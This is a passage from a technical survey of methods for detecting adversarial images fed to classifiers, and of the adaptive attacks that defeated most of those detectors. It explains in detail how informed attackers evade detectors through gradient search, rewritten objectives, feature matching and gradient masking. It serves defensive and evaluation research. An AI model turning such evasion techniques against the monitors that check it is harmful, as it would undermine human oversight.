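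They acknowledged that density may not work when the altered image lies very near the wrong class's surface, so they added the dropout check for those cases. Together, the two methods reached an area under the ROC curve of 92.6% on MNIST, with both ordinary digits and digits with random noise counted as unaltered.

Carlini and Wagner tested the premise most directly. Kernel density detected their attack on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of the detector. On CIFAR-10, the closest adversarial version of a test image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, so the detector would usually rate the original as more suspicious. The attacker had not tried to make the adversarial images look typical (a later section covers attackers who do).

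The 80% figure refutes the premise for this score, but not necessarily for the true density of natural images. The last hidden layer may be poorly suited to detecting attacks. The classifier computes its answer from that layer, so a successful attack must already have moved the image's features to the wrong class's side of the decision boundary. Whatever was odd about the pixels may no longer be detectable there.

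Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, found that earlier layers often separated unusual inputs better, including images altered by DeepFool. Their score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much ordinary data vary in each direction:

$$s(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

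Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. If the features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 adds 0.01 to the score in the first direction and 100 in the second. The kernel density above treats both shifts alike. But the Mahalanobis score is overly sensitive to shifts in directions where the training data are nearly constant, much as the late principal components were with the black border of MNIST.

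Lee and colleagues also computed the score at several layers and combined the results with weights learned from labelled examples. In addition, they moved each input a small step in the direction that makes it look more typical, a kind of reversed FGSM, because this helped separate ordinary inputs from unusual ones.

*Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) measures how the neighbours of a point are spread out, as opposed to how close they are. The volume of a ball of radius $r$ in $m$ dimensions grows like $r^m$, so the rate at which new neighbours appear as the radius grows gives an estimate of the dimension. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

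$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Estimates of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) can differ between two points whose neighbours are the same average distance away. If one point has neighbours at distances 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and another has them at 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28, the average is 0.25 for both, but the LID estimates are about 1.7 and 8.5. Ma and colleagues give a similar example in which an adversarial point and a normal point both have a kernel density of 0.92, but their LID estimates are 4.36 and 1.53 respectively. They expected adversarial inputs to have high LID because an image that has moved off one class's surface will have neighbours on several surfaces, which together span more dimensions.

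Ma and colleagues found that 20 neighbours from a random batch of 100 training images were enough for their estimate of local dimension. With ten equally common classes, such a batch holds about ten images of each class, so even an ordinary image's 20 neighbours must include images from other classes. The estimate is therefore hardly a local dimension in the strict sense, but it may still be a useful feature. Ma and colleagues computed it at each layer and trained a classifier on the results.

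### Confidence and energy

The cheapest scores need only the classifier's output. Maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the probability that the classifier assigns to its favourite class:

$$\max_i \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}.$$

A detector that flags inputs when the classifier's confidence is low works poorly against adversarial inputs, because attackers can directly control that confidence. In the panda example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", the attack made the classifier more confident, so any threshold that flagged the altered image would also have flagged the original.

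An attacker can easily make the classifier confident in the wrong class by raising the constant $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. At $\kappa=0$, the two leading classes are almost tied, so neither can have a probability much above 50%, and the image stands out from ordinary images that the classifier is sure about. If the wrong class's logit exceeds every other by at least $\kappa$, its probability is at least $1/(1+(N-1)e^{-\kappa})$, where $N$ is the number of classes. For ten classes and $\kappa=10$, this lower bound is 99.96%.

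The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020 for finding out-of-distribution inputs, is

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_i e^{Z(x)_i},$$

and a high energy counts as suspicious. Unlike the softmax probability, it depends on the overall level of the raw scores. Raw scores of 9 and 6 give the same probabilities as 5 and 2, about 95% and 5%, but the energies are $-9.05$ and $-5.05$. An input that activates no class strongly therefore stands out even if one class leads clearly.

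Energy is loosely linked to density, because any energy function defines a distribution proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$. But adding a constant to all of an image's raw scores doesn't change the usual training loss for classifiers, so training does not force the energy to match the density of the data. An attack that raises the wrong class's score far enough also lowers the energy.

Even without an attacker, low confidence is a weak sign that an input is unusual. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At a 5% false positive rate, maximum softmax probability flagged 32.5% of the house numbers. The Mahalanobis score flagged 54.5% in its basic form and 96.4% with both additions.

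The last number comes from a detector tuned on 1,000 house-number images. Tuning on FGSM images instead lowered it to 75.8%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the same change lowered it from 91.9% to 41.9%. The lower figures are more realistic because a defender rarely has samples of the unusual inputs in advance.

### The scores against four attacks

Lee and colleagues also tested three detectors on adversarial inputs, training each either on the attack it would face or on FGSM alone. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, in percent, for one network on CIFAR-10. In cells with two numbers, the first is for training on the same attack and the second is for training on FGSM.

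| Score | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with softmax probability | 86.0 | 96.8 / 3.1 | 68.1 / 68.3 | 58.7 / 53.2 |
| LID | 98.2 | 99.7 / 94.6 | 85.1 / 70.9 | 80.1 / 71.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.9 | 99.8 / 99.5 | 83.4 / 83.4 | 87.3 / 88.0 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a random attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. A value of 3.1% therefore means that this detector gave the ordinary image the more suspicious score about 97% of the time. On a second network, the same combination scored 16.2%.

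A likely reason is that BIM keeps perturbing the image after it has been misclassified, which pushes it deep into the wrong class and raises its density and softmax probability above normal. A detector trained on BIM can then learn to flag images that look too typical, which would explain the 96.8, while one trained on FGSM learns to flag images that look atypical. These features do carry information about attacks, but whether high or low values are suspicious depends on the attack, so the premise that attacks produce rare inputs fails again.

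Training on FGSM alone hardly reduced the Mahalanobis score's performance, which is an advantage over the other two. Its absolute performance on the Carlini-Wagner attack is less impressive, with an area under the ROC curve of 87.3%. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, that area would mean catching about 24% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

On the second network, the area under the curve was 95.8%. Lee and colleagues report in their introduction that 95.8% of attacks are flagged when 95% of ordinary images pass, but this figure appears to be that area, mislabeled. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the share of attacks flagged would be about 79%.

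Ma and colleagues had tested LID with the attacks' default settings and left variations in attack confidence to future work. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) raised the confidence parameter $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack and trained a separate LID detector for each value, which favours the defender. On CIFAR-10 the detection rate was 89% at $\kappa=0$, 65% at 10, 43% at 20 and 40% at 40. A single detector trained on all the values of $\kappa$ together did worse, with detection rates below 45% throughout. EAD, a related attack that also penalises the sum of absolute pixel changes, reduced detection to 43% at $\kappa=0$ under one of its two settings.

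They also crafted images on one network and used them against another. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 1% of the Carlini-Wagner images at $\kappa=0$, but the second network classified 96% of them correctly, so few needed catching. On MNIST at $\kappa=40$, the attack did transfer. The detector flagged 36% of the images and the network classified another 2% correctly, which leaves about 61% that fooled the network and passed the detector. None of these attackers knew about the detector.

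### House numbers and the likelihood failure

All the scores so far rely on the classifier that the attack has fooled. A generative model avoids this, because it learns the distribution of the images themselves and assigns each image a probability density, its likelihood. Glow, for instance, is a normalizing flow, a network $f$ that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can be run backwards. The numbers follow a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a Gaussian, and the likelihood is

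$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the second term accounts for how much $f$ stretches or shrinks space around $x$. Researchers usually report $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, in bits per dimension. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

A detector that flags low-likelihood images can fail badly, because a generative model may assign higher likelihood to images unlike its training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains house numbers. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the SVHN images 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap is about 3,300 bits,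 so the model gave a typical house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods had shifted, not just a few outliers. The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model and with other pairs of datasets, such as handwritten digits scored by a model trained on pictures of clothing. Averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't help. Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihoods of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. However, a model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

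Nalisnick and colleagues explained part of this with a calculation. SVHN and CIFAR-10 pixels have similar averages, but SVHN's vary less, by 11% to 21% depending on the colour channel. For a simplified Glow in which the stretching term is constant, and with the averages taken as equal, a second-order approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma_z^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right) \ge 0.$$

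The numbers in brackets are the differences in variance for the three colours, $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of $p_z$, and the $\alpha$s depend on the trained weights. Since the $\alpha$s are squared, no choice of weights can reverse the sign. House-number images lie inside the distribution of CIFAR-10 images, nearer its centre. The calculation also predicts that greying an image, which moves its pixels towards the middle of the range, will raise its likelihood, and it did.

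### Typicality, complexity and entropy

Being near the centre sounds like a good reason to call an image normal. In high dimensions it is not, and a Gaussian shows why. Take $d = 3072$ independent values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at a point depends only on its distance $r$ from the centre:

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{r^2}{2} - \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

A standard Gaussian in $d = 3072$ dimensions is densest at its centre, but almost none of its samples fall near there. A sample's squared distance from the centre, $r^2$, is a sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d} \approx 78$. Nearly all samples therefore have $r$ between 53 and 58. The density at the centre is $e^{1536}$ times that of a typical sample, but the outer shell has so much more volume that the chance of drawing a sample at less than half the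 typical distance from the centre is below 1 in $10^{424}$. If the centre is a plain grey image, the model will almost never generate that image, even though it gives it the highest likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that the same thing lay behind the house numbers. They proposed flagging likelihoods that are abnormal in either direction. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the test computes

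$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data, and flags the batch if $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds a threshold set on held-out ordinary images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and about 1% false positives, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and 100% of batches of ten. That is a large improvement on a rule that ranked the two datasets backwards, but the strong results require batches whose images all come from the same source. Larger batches did not always help. One model trained on clothing gave pictures of letters the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged 1% of batches even with 25 images in each.

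A correction that works on single images comes from Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. They noticed that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. When they took random noise and averaged it over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose steadily. As a measure of complexity they used $L(x)$, the size of the image in bits per dimension after lossless compression, and subtracted it:

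$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d} - L(x).$$

A high $S$ means a general-purpose compressor describes the image better than the trained model does, which suggests the model is the wrong one for this image. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, using $S$ raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN and from 0.024 to 1 for flat-colour images.

Images that resemble the training data are much harder to detect. CIFAR-100 reached 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN++, another generative model. Even these numbers are slightly inflated, because Serrà and colleagues compared each dataset with the CIFAR-10 training images. CIFAR-10's own test images scored 0.618 with Glow, although they should be indistinguishable from the training images and score 0.5. An adversarial input is even closer to ordinary data. Faint added noise would probably raise both terms of $S$, so the difference between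 them could rise or fall.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain why subtracting complexity works. If images come from a distribution $Q$, their average log-likelihood under a model $P_\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - H(Q).$$

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits $Q$, which is what a detector needs. The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how varied the images are and does not depend on the model. Simple images have low entropy, which can outweigh a large divergence. Subtracting the log-likelihood under a second, general model cancels the entropy on average, and a compressor can serve as the second model.

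Two of Nalisnick and colleagues' figures give a lower bound on the divergence between SVHN and a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Glow trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN test images, and no model can average less than the entropy of the data, so that entropy is at most 2.057. The CIFAR-10 model needed 2.389 for the same images, so at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image, must be divergence. The CIFAR-10 model's likelihood therefore did include the mismatch with SVHN, but the difference in entropy between the two datasets masked it.

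Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem criticise the typicality test on the same grounds. The test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not that of the incoming data, so an unfamiliar dataset can differ in both entropy and divergence and still have a normal likelihood if the differences cancel. They also concede that entropy is unlikely to be the full explanation. If house numbers and CIFAR-10 images never overlap, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers a density of zero. Real models give them a positive density, so imperfect fit must be part of the problem.

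### Small alterations and diffusion models

House numbers are harmless, yet they differ from ordinary images far more than adversarial inputs do. In the Gaussian example, suppose that each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about right for CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner attack's average L2 change of 0.169 is then 0.68 standard deviations over the whole image. A change of that size in a random direction would typically change $r^2$ by one or two units, compared with a natural spread of 78. Even directly towards or away from the centre, it would change $r^2$ by about 75.

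Real images vary much less in some directions than in others. If ordinary images have a standard deviation of only 0.001 in some direction, a shift of 0.01 adds about 100 to the squared distance, which is more than its natural spread. So a likelihood score can detect small attacks if they move the image in directions where ordinary images hardly vary, and if the model has learned those directions accurately. Testing the score on images of house numbers checks neither condition, so the results are little evidence of how well it detects attacks.

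Diffusion models offer a way to keep more of this information. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, and its output gives an estimate of $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, the direction in which density rises fastest among images with noise level $t$. A likelihood is one number, whereas this gradient has an entry for every pixel value. The expected perturbation score (EPS), which Shuhai Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, averages it over noise levels:

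$$\mathrm{EPS}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,T)}\left[\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right].$$

Their detector, EPS-AD, works in four steps:

1. Add noise to the image at a series of levels.
2. Use a pretrained diffusion model to estimate the gradient at each level.
3. Average the gradients into one vector.
4. Measure how far this vector lies from those of a reference set of ordinary images, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

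Averaging over noise levels matters because the gradient at a single level can be unreliable and no one level is best for every alteration. In the Gaussian example, the gradient at $x$ is $-x$. Its length is about 55 for a typical sample and 0 at the centre, so comparing gradients distinguishes typical samples from the plain grey image that likelihood ranked first.

The MMD normally compares two sets. With a single test vector $e$ and $n$ reference vectors $e_i$, its square is

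$$k(e,e) - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(e,e_i) + \text{a constant},$$

where the kernel $k$ measures similarity. For a Gaussian kernel $k(e,e)$ is always 1, so only the middle term varies, and that term is a kernel density with its sign reversed. EPS-AD is thus a relative of Feinman and colleagues' detector, with gradients from a diffusion model in place of the classifier's hidden features. This may be a substantial improvement, because an attack on the classifier has no particular reason to make an image look typical to a separate diffusion model.

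The method requires many runs of a large network for each image, and the diffusion model must have been trained on similar pictures. The cat in thick fog is still a problem because its gradients may be as unusual as those of an attacked image. Distance from ordinary images can't distinguish the two unless the kernel has been trained on attacks, and it is then unclear how well the kernel transfers to new ones.

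## Results against attackers who know the detector

Nearly all the detection rates so far were measured against attackers who ignored the detector. An informed attacker has more work to do but usually faces no new kind of difficulty. The detector computes its score by a fixed series of operations on the image, which an attacker who has the detector can also run. If those operations are smooth, the attacker can use gradient search to lower the detection score, just as they use it to raise the classifier's loss.

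A successful attack proves that some alteration within the budget gets a wrong answer past the detector, but a failed attack proves much less, because the search may have missed alterations that would have worked. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is therefore enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can work.

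### The extra distortion that ten detectors required

Every detector fails if the attacker can change the image enough, so Carlini and Wagner measured how much more an attacker who knew the detector had to change. They searched for the smallest change that fooled both the classifier and the detector, and compared its average L2 size (the distortion) with that of the smallest change that fooled the classifier alone.

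| Detector | Dataset | Classifier alone | With detector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.10 |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.13 |
| Side network on an inner layer (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.34 |
| Dropout check (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.80 |
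| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.86 |

On MNIST, the first two detectors caught about 98% of attacks of this kind when the attacker was unaware of them, but none when the attacker knew about them. Evading them took 10% to 13% more distortion. Evading the inner-layer detector took 34% more, but the original distortion was tiny, and even the larger one averages only about one grey level out of 255, which nobody would see.

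On MNIST, kernel density forced the attacker to distort images more than any other detector did. (The paper ranks dropout first, although its own figure for kernel density is higher.) The distortion needed was 3.81, or about 35 grey levels per pixel, which is large enough that people begin to notice something wrong with the digit. This is a real gain, but only on MNIST, because on CIFAR-10 the density score had already failed against attackers who didn't know about the detector.

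Dropout is the only detector that also made a large difference on CIFAR-10. The distortion rose to 1.1, which is 6.5 times the 0.169 in the table, although Carlini and Wagner describe the increase as fivefold. The attacker can't know which units dropout will switch off, so the alteration has to work on many versions of the network at once, which is about as hard as fooling a network whose parameters the attacker has never seen. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. Even so, 98% of attacks succeeded, and a change of about five grey levels is still invisible in a colour photograph.

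The other detectors did worse. Blurring the image before classifying it is equivalent to adding one more layer to the network, and attacking the enlarged network needed no extra distortion. Another design, which reduced each MNIST digit to its first 25 principal components, was less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence. It nearly tripled the distortion an attack needed compared with the same small network on all 784 components, but that small network was unusually easy to fool.

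Keeping the detector secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one copy of the extra-class detector on each half, and tested attacks built on the first copy against the second. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time at a distortion of 5.3. The same procedure succeeded equally often on undefended networks, at a distortion of 5.1. Secrecy raised the required distortion from about 2 to about 5, but the detector accounted for only 4% of the higher figure. Against the kernel density detector, the attacker needed only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, to succeed at the same distortion as before.

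### Gradient masking

The dropout check caught 60% of the adversarial inputs in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. A designer who stopped there could have reported a fair degree of robustness. The dropout score is computed from class probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, and this makes the attack's objective hard to optimize with gradient search. After Carlini and Wagner rewrote the objective, their attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

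Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are no use for finding adversarial inputs, even though such inputs exist. It does not by itself make a detector more secure. For example, suppose a defender replaces a detector's smooth score with 1 if it exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The new detector flags exactly the same images, so the same alterations defeat the system. But the new score's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attack that relies on it will fail. The attacker can get around this by using the original smooth score or an approximation to it.

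Athalye and colleagues found three design features that hide gradients in this way. Some operations, such as rounding, have no useful gradient. Randomness makes the gradient of any single run a poor guide to average behaviour. In a very long chain of computations, the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and the other partly.

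One of the seven was the local intrinsic dimensionality score, which Ma and colleagues had proposed, though not as a complete defence. An informed attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8 grey levels, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5%.

The same paper lists five signs that a test has failed to find attacks that exist:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
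- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial inputs that gradient search missed.
- An attacker with an unlimited budget does not succeed every time.
- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.

Most signs of a bad test follow from the fact that an attacker with more knowledge or freedom can do everything a more restricted attacker can. Any alteration within 4 grey levels is also within 8, so if the reported success rate falls as the limit is raised, the search at the higher limit must have missed alterations that would have succeeded. A test that shows none of these signs may still be bad, because a search may miss the same inputs at every limit.

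### Defences that their designers had already attacked

In 2017, few designers tested their defences against informed attackers, usually called adaptive attackers. By 2020, nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from the main machine learning conferences, almost all of which had been tested against adaptive attacks by their own designers, and defeated every one. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those the designers had used. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

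Four of the thirteen defenses are mainly detectors. The noise test of Roth and colleagues had caught 99% of PGD images with about 1% false positives. Temporal Dependency checks a speech recording by comparing the transcript of one part with the transcript of the whole. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training trains detectors on attacks. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* tests how an image's label responds to random noise and to deliberate attack.

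Tramèr and colleagues sorted the lessons of their attacks into six themes. One of these, an objective that does not match the attacker's goal, applies to all four detectors but to only one of the other nine defences, probably because a detector gives the attacker two conditions to meet and it is easy to combine them badly. Suppose an attack maximises the sum of how far the image is past the border into a wrong class and how far the detection score is below the threshold. One alteration gets $-1$ and $5$, for a total of 4, and another gets $1$ and $1$, for a total of 2. Even a perfect search would return the first, although the classifier still labels that image correctly and only the second defeats the system. A designer who sees this attack fail may wrongly conclude that the detector is strong.

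Detectors that examine inner layers are vulnerable because an attacker can aim for an image whose features at some layer match those of an ordinary picture from another class. If the match were exact, every score computed from that layer would be the same for both images. In practice the match is approximate, and the perturbation budget limits how close it can get, but this approach worked against many of the detectors.

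In this study, to "circumvent" a defence means to push its accuracy well below what its designers had claimed, though not always to zero. For most of the thirteen defences, accuracy fell to that of a model with no defence. The paper states that some of the ideas might still help if they were implemented and tested properly.

### Four detectors at two budgets

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, developed a general attack method that addresses the problem of mismatched objectives. They call it perturbation waste when an attack uses its budget on a condition it has already met, as with the alteration that scored $-1$ and $5$ above. Their search works only on the unmet condition, and one version also avoids steps that would undo progress on the other.

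They tested four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training that an attack is likely to stumble on, and flags inputs whose inner activations resemble them.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's inner activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier that works on a transformed version of the image.
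- The steganalysis detector borrows methods for finding hidden messages in pictures and examines the differences between neighbouring pixels.

The table shows the share of attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector, for the better of the attack's two versions. The designers' own figures come from their original papers. Budgets are L-infinity distances on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Designers' figure | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 0.031, 5% false positives | Budget 0.031, 50% false positives |
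|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis (ImageNet) | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

According to the paper's summary, the attack brought all four defenses to 0% accuracy with a 0% detection rate. This is true at the larger budget with 5% false positives, but at a budget of 0.01, less than three grey levels, Dense Layer Analysis still stopped about one attack in six. The overall conclusion still clearly holds at the smaller budget. The attacks were also targeted, meaning that the classifier had to give one particular wrong answer chosen at random, which is harder to achieve than any wrong answer.

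The last column shows the most damaging result, that a defender who rejected half of all ordinary images would still let through most of the attacks. The adversarial images generally scored as less suspicious than ordinary ones, so a stricter threshold mainly removed ordinary images.

The honeypot defence had an area under the ROC curve of 0.994 against FGSM from an unaware attacker, but at the usual threshold it stopped none of the informed attack's images. Bryniarski and colleagues sent their adversarial images for this detector and Dense Layer Analysis to the original designers, who confirmed that the attack worked. The steganalysis result is slightly less direct, because they rebuilt that detector themselves and replaced its final classifier, which was hard to attack with gradients, with a small neural network. Their result shows that the pixel statistics are unreliable, but they did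 not test the published system exactly as it was.

### Training the detector on attacks aimed at it

An obvious defense is to train the detector on attacks designed with knowledge of it. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) did this in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, using a method called RADAR. They left the classifier unchanged and trained the detector on batches of half ordinary and half adversarial images. They recomputed the adversarial images for each batch, using the attack devised by Bryniarski and colleagues, so that the images always targeted the current version of the detector.

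Before RADAR training, the detectors separated PGD images from ordinary ones perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.00 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Attackers who knew the detector and had an L-infinity budget of 16/255 brought the average down to 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and practically zero on the other two. After RADAR training, the averages were 0.98 or 0.99 on all three. At a 5% false positive rate, the attack's average success rate fell from between 84% and 99% to 2% or less, and its highest success rate against any single detector was 6%. If these numbers are right, they reverse the pattern of the previous seven years, when attackers who knew the detector could usually evade it.

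There are good reasons to doubt Lapid and colleagues' results, because attacks generally became less successful as the budget grew. This is the fifth warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list. The detector cannot be the cause, because an attacker with a larger budget could have used the smaller alterations. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the success rate reached 17% at some budgets. If that peak came at a small budget, as the trend suggests, at least 17% of attacks on the same detector should also succeed at 16/255, where the paper reports 6% or less.

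Lapid and colleagues also found that the attack's progress stalled after a few steps, which they interpreted as robustness. It could be, but masked gradients would produce the same result. Their reported step size of 0.03 is almost half the budget of 16/255, so the search may have been too coarse to find small regions in which both models err. They tested with the attack used in training and a close relative of it. Bryniarski and colleagues had warned against applying their own method to new defences without adapting it, and Tramèr and colleagues had found that a defence trained on attacks that search badly does not resist better ones.

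A second attempt at the same idea reached much lower numbers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, started with a copy of the classifier, the verifier, and trained it to recover the original label of images that had been altered to fool both networks. The original classifier, which stays fixed, still gives the system's answer $\hat y(x)$. The detection score is the probability that the verifier assigns to all other answers:

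$$s(x) = 1 - \pi_{\text{verifier}}(\hat y(x) \mid x).$$

If the classifier predicts "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 8%, the score is 0.92. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set to flag about 5% of ordinary images.

The method's other component is a set of activation signatures, which it uses only during training. Each signature records up to 256 inner activations that best distinguish genuine members of a class from images altered so that the network misclassifies them as that class. The signatures help produce adversarial images that resemble the target class in both the network's inner activations and its output.

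Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the verifier themselves with full knowledge of its score, and repeated the experiments with three random seeds. For each test, they kept 1,000 altered images that had fooled the classifier. The table shows the verifier's results on these images.

| Dataset | Caught at 1% false positives, L-infinity 8/255 | Passed at about 5% false positives, L-infinity 8/255 | Passed at about 5% false positives, L2 3.0 |
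|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 25% | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 29% | 51% | 38% |

The verifier missed more than half of the attacks, but four older scores attacked in the same way each missed at least 97%: maximum softmax probability, energy, a version of the Mahalanobis distance, and a classifier on inner activations. Two attacks not used to train the verifier, both with the L-infinity budget, gave almost the same results as the attack used in training.

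On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the L2 attack passed about 95% of the time. At a nominal 5% false positive rate, the verifier flagged under 3% of the altered images, a lower rate than for real ones. Part of the reason may be the size of the budget rather than the change of measure. In a 32 by 32 colour image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 allows a considerably larger alteration. In an STL-10 image at its original 96 by 96 pixels, the same change gives a distance of 5.2, so 3.0 is the tighter limit. If the experiments used the full-size images, that would also explain why STL-10 is the exception.

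Removing training on informed attacks raised the share of attacks that passed on CIFAR-10 from 54% to 99.8% in one matched comparison, so this training provides nearly all of the system's resistance to them. The signatures made detection slightly worse, with 57% of attacks passing on CIFAR-10 when they were used and 51% when they were not. They did improve the verifier's own accuracy on ordinary images, but this matters less than it seems to, because the classifier provides the system's answers and the thresholds already fix the false positive rate.

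The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier that checks another classifier's answers, and it gives about as much protection as one would expect from such a classifier. It stopped roughly 43% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues had measured 47% accuracy at the same budget for the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues, although those attacks could succeed with any wrong answer. The verifier system also keeps the unmodified classifier's 93% accuracy on ordinary images, apart from the roughly 5% that it refuses.

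At the same budget, 8/255, and with 5% false positives, Lapid and colleagues report that only 0.2% of attacks on RADAR succeeded, even though any wrong answer counted as a success, which should have made the attacker's task easier. The two methods differ in many details, and RADAR's detector could be better. But both detectors learned from informed attacks, and the gap between 0.2% and 57% is so large that a difference in the strength of the attacks is the more likely explanation. *Learning to Verify* does not test attacks on RADAR, so it doesn't settle the question.

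### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector that relies on one classifier's inner layers doesn't work with another classifier, because the two networks represent images differently. RADAR's detectors avoid this problem by using the image itself, and most of them kept an area under the curve of at least 0.99 when Lapid and colleagues paired them with classifiers that weren't used in their training. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to transfer a detector that does depend on inner layers to a new classifier.

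GraphRectify turns the features from each of four stages of the old classifier into a list of 128 numbers. A small graph network compares the four lists and computes the detection score. This network stays fixed after the switch to a new classifier. Only the parts that translate the new features into the old format need training, along with small corrections based on the old classifier's response to the same image. The old classifier must therefore keep running alongside the new one.

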